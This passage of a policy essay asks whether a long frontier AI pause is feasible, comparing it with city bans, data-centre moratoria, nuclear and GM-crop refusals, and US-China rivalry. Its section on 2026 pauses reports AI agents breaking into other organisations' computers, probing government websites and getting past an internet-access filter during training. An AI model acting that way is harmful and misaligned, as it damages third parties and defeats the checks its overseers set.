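Laws did restrict Clearview, which other companies' promises could not do. Illinois has required companies since 2008 to get consent before collecting people's biometric data. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under that law by agreeing not to sell access to its face database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States, though it can still sell to police in most of the country. European regulators have had less success. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, and the company replied that it had no office or customers in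 the European Union and that EU law did not apply to it. A foreign AI developer could respond the same way to a government that tried to enforce a frontier pause against it.

A promise by the few leading frontier developers would have the weakness that Clearview exploited, because it would bind only those who made it. Their work is harder to copy than Google's unreleased search engine, since a new entrant would need a huge number of chips as well as skilled engineers. The promise could hold for as long as copying stayed that hard. If the signatories were the only developers close to the frontier, they would gain time, but a rule would need to cover the other developers before they caught up.

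### What Washington and Beijing say

American leaders treat frontier AI as a race. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Three months later, Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and the United States might end up under the power of Chinese AI. In July 2025, the White House titled its AI policy *Winning the Race*.

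Vance's answer almost exactly matches the second table, in which pausing alone is the worst result. He said he could not tell whether China would join a pause, not that a joint pause would be bad. A government that gives this reason should be more willing to pause if it can inspect the other side. But officials can also cite China to avoid a pause they dislike for other reasons, such as lost profits and growth.

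China's leaders have not offered to stop either. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. The following month his government set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027. The government could pursue both common safety rules and rapid adoption, but its adoption plans would be hard to reconcile with a long pause.

In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI, while American officials continued to speak against slowing down. The governments can use the dialogue to discuss what each would need to see before it trusted the other to stop, but the talks won't raise *p* until inspectors get some access. To change the payoffs, the governments would have to agree on what to forbid and then let outsiders check data centres that both treat as strategic assets.

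Supporters of the city bans never had to persuade a competitor to stop first. San Francisco could ban police facial recognition whether or not China's police kept using it, and a supervisor who distrusted Beijing had, if anything, one more reason to vote for the ban.

### Whether a ban in the United States would be enough

PauseAI thinks the United States, or even California alone, could begin a pause without China, because the rest of the world is "pretty far behind". Whether this works depends on how far behind other countries are and how fast they are advancing.

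Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025 it had estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by an average of about three months. The two estimates cover different groups of models, since some of the leading open models in those years were American.

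These estimates rest on test scores, which a follower can raise by training on a stronger model's answers. China may therefore be more than seven months behind. But the gap would have to be many times larger to protect a long pause.

Suppose the American developers stop with a lead of *L* months, and the followers carry on at a speed *v*, where 1 is the speed at which they advanced before. The followers reach the frozen frontier after

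*L* ÷ *v*

months. A seven-month lead lasts seven months if *v* is 1, and 14 months if the followers slow to half their old speed.

Chinese developers might well slow down if American developers paused. They learn from American research and can copy features of American products, and a pause would give them less to copy. The United States could also stop selling them chips. But they might speed up instead. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in a 2023 debate, expected less cautious researchers to join laboratories in countries that had not paused, and governments there to invest more to get ahead. At one and a half times their old speed, Chinese developers would close a seven-month gap in less than five months.

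PauseAI's claim is therefore plausible for a six-month pause, though with little margin, and wrong for a prohibition on superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarises the 2023 debate, describes a pause designed around this limit. The leading developers would wait until they were about to create dangerous AI, then pause for nearly the whole of their lead to do safety research. They could pause for almost two years if China were two years behind, but for less than seven months if it were seven months behind. They would also have to know how far behind China was and when they were about to create dangerous AI.

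Pausing alone might still help the United States persuade China to join. PauseAI argues that a government that considers frontier AI a danger to its own people will treat foreign development as a national security threat and work to stop it. An American pause would also show China that the United States means what it says. But the United States would still need a way to stop Chinese development. The most obvious one is to restrict chip exports, and American policy has not consistently tightened those restrictions. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved customers in China.

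An unconditional pause would also weaken the United States' bargaining position. In the second table, a rival facing a country that has already stopped gets 6 by continuing and only 4 by joining. The rival would have more reason to join if the other country had promised to stop only while the rival did. A law could set a pause that begins when China's does and ends if inspectors catch either side cheating. Such a pause would take longer to start than the ban PauseAI describes, but it would not depend on a lead of a few months.

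A ban in California alone would be weaker still. Many of the leading developers have their headquarters there, but they can train models in data centres in other states, and a company under enough pressure could also move its staff. The state might reach some of them by regulating anyone who does business with Californians, as it does in other fields. Even so, rivals elsewhere in the United States would start much closer to the frontier than Chinese developers do, so California could lose its lead to other states even if China never caught up.

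## Refusals that come closer to a frontier pause

A long frontier pause would be expensive, cover a whole field, give rivals a chance to overtake and have to last for years. The facial recognition bans did little to test any of these conditions, except that in some cities they have lasted for years. A few other refusals come closer. Hundreds of American communities have halted the construction of data centres, which every frontier developer needs, and in 2026 two leading AI companies stopped part of their own training. Earlier, protesters helped to end nuclear power in Germany and to keep genetically modified crops out of most European fields.

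### The New Orleans data-centre ban

New Orleans relaxed its facial recognition ban in 2022, but on 28 January 2026 its council banned data centres across the city for one year. A company called MS Solar Grid Data had met residents of New Orleans East to discuss building one there. Verite News reported that the company had not yet applied to the city and that Mayor Helena Moreno had learned of the plan from the news.

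New Orleans paused data centre construction through an interim zoning district, which stops building while planners write permanent rules. The city's zoning code did not define a data centre, and council president JP Morrell said a ban without a definition would leave loopholes. According to Fight Back! News' *New Orleans*, builders had already tried to pass off data centres as office buildings with computers in them. A frontier pause would likewise need a careful definition of training that covered its later stages.

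Many residents wanted more than a year's delay. Some objected to the appeals process, which could let a developer build despite the ban, though Morrell said city law required one. Edith Romero, the anti-surveillance organiser, reminded the council that it had backed down on facial recognition and said this justified the community's mistrust. That reversal had made some of the people most likely to support the next ban doubt that the ban would last. A government that ended an AI pause early might face similar doubts when it proposed another.

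The council gave up little, because nobody had applied to build anything. Elsewhere in Louisiana, Meta kept building a data centre whose price had risen from $10 billion to $27 billion.

### Moratoria in other cities and states

Chang's *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (2026) reports that American communities passed more than 300 temporary or permanent bans on data centres between 2023 and June 2026, most of them in 2026. Many are short. Memphis, a centre of the industry because of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, rejected a one-year halt in October in favour of 135 days. CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* reports that existing sites can keep running during the halt.

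San Diego's council voted unanimously that month for a 45-day halt, after a developer suggested building a 400-megawatt data centre on a Navy site. The halt was due to expire around mid-December, but the council can extend it for nearly two years, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026). Edmond, Oklahoma, has already extended its moratorium to the end of June 2027, as Greenwood reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026).

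On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* notes that several of these limits last only a set period, such as 180 days, or apply only above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts. A much tougher measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). People who distrust their council as much as Romero does might prefer a rule like that.

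New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul halted new environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers* reports that the halt ends once the state finishes writing standards for these data centres. Projects that already had permits could go ahead, according to Dent's *New York enacts first US ban on data center construction* (2026). The order still halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

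Unlike the facial recognition bans, New York's data-centre moratorium turned away investment that other places could obviously compete for. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the data-centre operator Digital Realty said the order would probably push investment out of the state. Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* reports a warning from Daniel Castro, who had opposed San Francisco's facial recognition ban, that companies might build overseas instead. Maine's governor had vetoed a similar freeze in the spring.

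So far the bans have hardly slowed construction nationally. They have delayed 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts expected to come online in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. But the research group Data Center Watch found that local opposition of all kinds, including bans, blocked or delayed $68 billion of projects between April and June 2026, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). State law often protects projects that officials have already approved, so the votes of November 2026 will have most of their effect later.

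Investors' worry about further restrictions after those votes contributed to a large sell-off of AI-related shares, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*, which relays a Guardian report. But the restrictions may benefit owners of existing data centres, who are likely to face less competition and may charge higher rents, according to National Law Review. Similarly, companies that already had plenty of computing power could have a reason to support a pause that froze its supply.

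### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres. Their *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced on 25 March, would keep it in place until Congress passes laws that protect the public from the dangers of AI. The ban on upgrades would stop companies from replacing old chips with faster ones in the same building. A text published by Sanders's office covers sites used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

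The Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance, and Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that it still had few supporters in Congress by July. Its prospects improved in November, when the Democrats won both chambers. On 17 November, several members and members-elect held a press conference at the Capitol to demand its passage, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

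Congress is still unlikely to pass it soon. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) reports that the Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats. They would normally need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and 67 to override a veto from President Trump, who wants more data centres. The measures Democrats proposed in the weeks after the election were much narrower and would ban data centres only on public land.

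Even if the bill passed, developers could continue training models in the data centres they already have. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept halving every eight months, a year later the same hardware would be as useful as about 2.8 times as much hardware today (2^(12/8)). A national moratorium would therefore slow frontier AI, perhaps considerably, without stopping it.

State and local rules are easier to get around. An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, so the 32,000 chips needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would draw about 45 megawatts. A developer could fit them into a new data centre in New York without reaching the state's 50-megawatt limit. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, partly because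 of opposition to larger ones.

### Why people oppose data centres

Most opponents are worried about their electricity bills, water and neighbourhoods. National Law Review lists power demand, the size of the buildings and a local say in decisions among the voters' main concerns. At the November press conference, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine complained about energy prices, the strain on the grid and dirty air and water. A developer can meet many of these objections by paying for its own power supply or building somewhere else, but neither would reassure somebody who fears superintelligence.

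The bill's sponsors do have AI itself in mind. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, also calls for a ban on superintelligence. After the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause in advanced AI development.

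People who worry about their bills and people who worry about extinction can vote for the same moratorium. That makes it easier to adopt but harder to keep, because people worried about bills may be satisfied once Congress protects ratepayers. The 40 local victories therefore show that Americans will restrict the AI industry when it affects their neighbourhoods, but they are only weak evidence that Americans would stop AI development because it is dangerous.

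### After the 2023 letter

No general pause followed the open letter of March 2023, which had called for one lasting six months. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its planned competitor to GPT-4. In July, Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signatories, announced a new AI company. No government imposed the moratorium that the letter proposed as an alternative.

OpenAI's position was less clear. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He also criticised the letter, so the delay looks more like a gap in OpenAI's schedule than compliance. A six-month pause can be hard to distinguish from normal business, because developers often take months to prepare the next large training run.

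Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new version without that commitment took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's decision to limit its promise to pause is more direct evidence about frontier AI than any city's vote on facial recognition. Its leaders took the danger seriously enough to make the promise, but after 29 months they limited it because rivals might not stop. Amazon's and Microsoft's promises about police facial recognition have lasted longer, but those companies were giving up a minor product. Anthropic's change still leaves open the possibility of a pause by a company that is far ahead, or by several companies at once.

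### The pauses of August and September 2026

The developers did stop some work in 2026, after their own systems broke into other organisations' computers. In July OpenAI found that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra*, published in September, that pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

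On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused its riskier environments for reinforcement learning (simulated tasks on which a model practises). That pause lasted several weeks, but other work continued, and Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September.

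OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and within days announced a pause covering other training, testing and operation of its most capable models. The announcement doesn't make entirely clear whether this included all training or only work in which the models use tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

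OpenAI's competitors did not stop when it did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said that companies should pace frontier development, but their shared commitment was to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

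These pauses show that a leading developer can sometimes stop despite competition. OpenAI halted work on its most important product and postponed a release while its competitors carried on. But the incidents also gave it a commercial reason to pause, because it could hardly sell agents that attacked other companies. It would probably have paused for that reason even if nobody could get developers to give up a model they were able to control, so the pause is weak evidence that anyone could.

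### Harrison's method

Charlie Harrison, who researched AI protests in 2023, thought people were comparing AI with the wrong technologies. Suleyman based his law of proliferation mainly on general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press. Harrison replied that individual tinkerers developed many of these, whereas a few rich companies are building frontier AI while the United States and China compete. He therefore looked for technologies that people had developed for reasons similar to those behind AI, chiefly profit and rivalry between states, and had wanted to restrain for similar reasons, such as fear of a future catastrophe. He chose cases in which protest or public advocacy might have made a difference.

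For each case he estimated how much the protesters had contributed. If *R* is the event that somebody restrained the technology, the contribution is

Δ = *P*(*R* | protests) − *P*(*R* | no protests).

He put this at 10 to 30 percentage points for Germany's nuclear exit, 30 to 50 for Europe's halt on new genetically modified (GM) crops, and 30 to 60 for the cancellation of the SCoPEx geoengineering test.

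Harrison originally measured the effect of protests as 100% minus the probability of restraint without them. A reader objected that this treats restraint as certain merely because it happened. Suppose the chance of a halt on GM crops was 60% with protests and 20% without them. Protests then raised the chance by 40 percentage points, but the original measure would put their effect at 80. Harrison agreed and changed the definition, though another reader still found the ranges confusing.

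The corrected figures are guesses too, because nobody can observe a Europe without the protests. Harrison spent only a few hours on most cases, though he studied GM crops for longer, and he disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. He also estimated how much protests change the chance of an outcome, which is a narrower question than whether a pause is feasible. If protesters raised the chance of a pause from 1% to 11%, they would have achieved a lot, but a pause would still be unlikely.

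### Nuclear power, GM crops and geoengineering

Germany gave up a valuable technology when it phased out nuclear power. In 2010 its government extended the lives of its nuclear power stations, which was expected to earn energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, huge protests broke out and the Green party threatened the government in state elections. Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a moratorium, and parliament then voted for the phase-out. The last reactors closed in April 2023, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy more expensive. Companies sued for billions of euros, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion.

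German voters had seen a nuclear disaster before their country gave up nuclear power, which it could replace with other sources or imported electricity. France's reactors also gave France no strategic advantage over Germany. A country that paused frontier AI would have no comparable substitute, and it might fear a rival that continued development.

The campaign against GM crops succeeded without a disaster. European opinion turned against the crops between 1996 and 1999, helped by unrelated events such as mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Governments stopped approving new GM crops from 1999 until about 2003, and European farmers grew very few afterwards. Harrison counted about 0.1 million hectares in Europe and more than 70 million in the United States. Campaigners spoke more about injustice and the power of companies such as Monsanto than about risk.

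Europe's refusal of genetically modified (GM) crops did not stop American companies from developing and selling them, and Europe kept importing GM products. The halt still worked for Europeans who did not want the crops grown nearby. A frontier pause with the same result would fail, because the dangerous systems would exist elsewhere and their effects could cross borders.

SCoPEx was a Harvard project to study particles that might cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In 2021 the researchers planned a test flight in northern Sweden that would not have released any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people there, and several environmental groups demanded its cancellation. Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold about a month later, and the university ended the project in 2024.

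This case resembles a frontier pause in one important way, because opponents stopped the research before anyone could use the result. But Harvard had little money at stake, and a university is more sensitive to public criticism than a company that has already invested billions. Geoengineering tests also went ahead elsewhere. A small American company, Make Sunsets, later released particles from balloons in Mexico.

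Harrison also considered Sweden's nuclear weapons programme, which involved a much more dangerous rival. Sweden could have built a bomb by the late 1950s but formally gave up in 1968, while the Soviet Union remained heavily armed. Protesters helped turn opinion against the bomb, though Harrison credited them with only 1 to 15 points. The government also thought that a small arsenal would deter little, cost too much and perhaps draw Sweden into a war. Sweden was never a leading nuclear power, and the countries that were did not stop when it did.

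One critic of Harrison's comparisons replied that AI companies might spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, which none of these industries could have done. Harrison answered that actual spending mattered more than potential spending. American biotechnology companies had spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, which he thought probably exceeded what AI companies were spending. That comparison is out of date, because large technology companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on congressional elections by autumn 2026, according to Common Dreams. They still lost the local votes on data centres, but those voters had their own reasons to oppose the buildings.

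### How the cases compare

The table scores each refusal from 0 to 2 on the four features of a long frontier pause. A 0 means the feature was missing or weak, and a 2 means it was strong. For duration, 0 means less than a year, 1 means one to five years or a mixed record, and 2 means more than five years. The table omits the 2023 letter and Anthropic's former pledge because neither is known to have stopped any training.

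| Refusal | Cost | Scope | Rivals | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition bans | 0: most cities lost little | 0: one use by city staff | 0: no rival gained power over a city | 1: some have lasted over six years, others ended within three |
| Data-centre moratoria | 1: $10 billion halted in New York, little in most towns | 1: an input to all large AI, but only new sites | 1: other places can take the investment | 0: mostly a year or less |
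| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses | 1: lost weeks and a shelved release | 1: some work on leading models at two companies | 2: competitors kept releasing models | 0: weeks in August, no end date set in September |
| Germany's nuclear exit | 2: working power stations | 1: all nuclear power in one country | 0: neighbours' reactors gave them no power over Germany | 2: decided in 2011 and completed in 2023 |
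| Europe's refusal of GM crops | 1: a profitable product for farmers and seed companies | 1: most cultivation, but not research | 1: American companies went ahead | 2: very little cultivation since 1999 |
| SCoPEx | 0: a small university project | 1: research itself, but one experiment | 0: no country was racing to run the test | 2: on hold from 2021, then abandoned |
| Sweden's nuclear weapons | 1: a weapon some leaders wanted, but of doubtful use | 2: a whole development programme | 2: the Soviet Union stayed armed | 2: since 1968 |

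Adding up the scores would be misleading because each feature makes the others harder to bear. A company can accept a large loss for two weeks, and a country can accept a small one for decades. A long frontier pause would impose a large loss for years while a rival might be catching up. No case in the table scores 2 on both cost and rivals.

Germany's nuclear exit and Europe's refusal of GM crops are better evidence than the facial recognition bans of whether voters can defeat a profitable industry and make the result last for many years. They don't show that a country would do the same if it expected a foreign power to gain control over it. Sweden's decision not to build the bomb comes closer, but Sweden concluded that the bomb would make it less safe. A government would probably pause frontier AI if it came to believe that building the technology was dangerous even for the country that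 built it first.

The data-centre moratoria are more useful as evidence about current American politics. They show that hostility to the AI industry can win elections in many kinds of places, including some where people have little interest in AI safety. Their effect on training is still small, and most will expire before anyone can tell whether voters would keep them if that required large sacrifices.

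OpenAI's pauses are the closest match in subject, because the company stopped frontier work while its rivals continued. They would be much stronger evidence if Google and Anthropic had stopped too, or if OpenAI had held back a model it knew how to control. As it was, OpenAI decided for itself what to stop and when it would be safe to resume.
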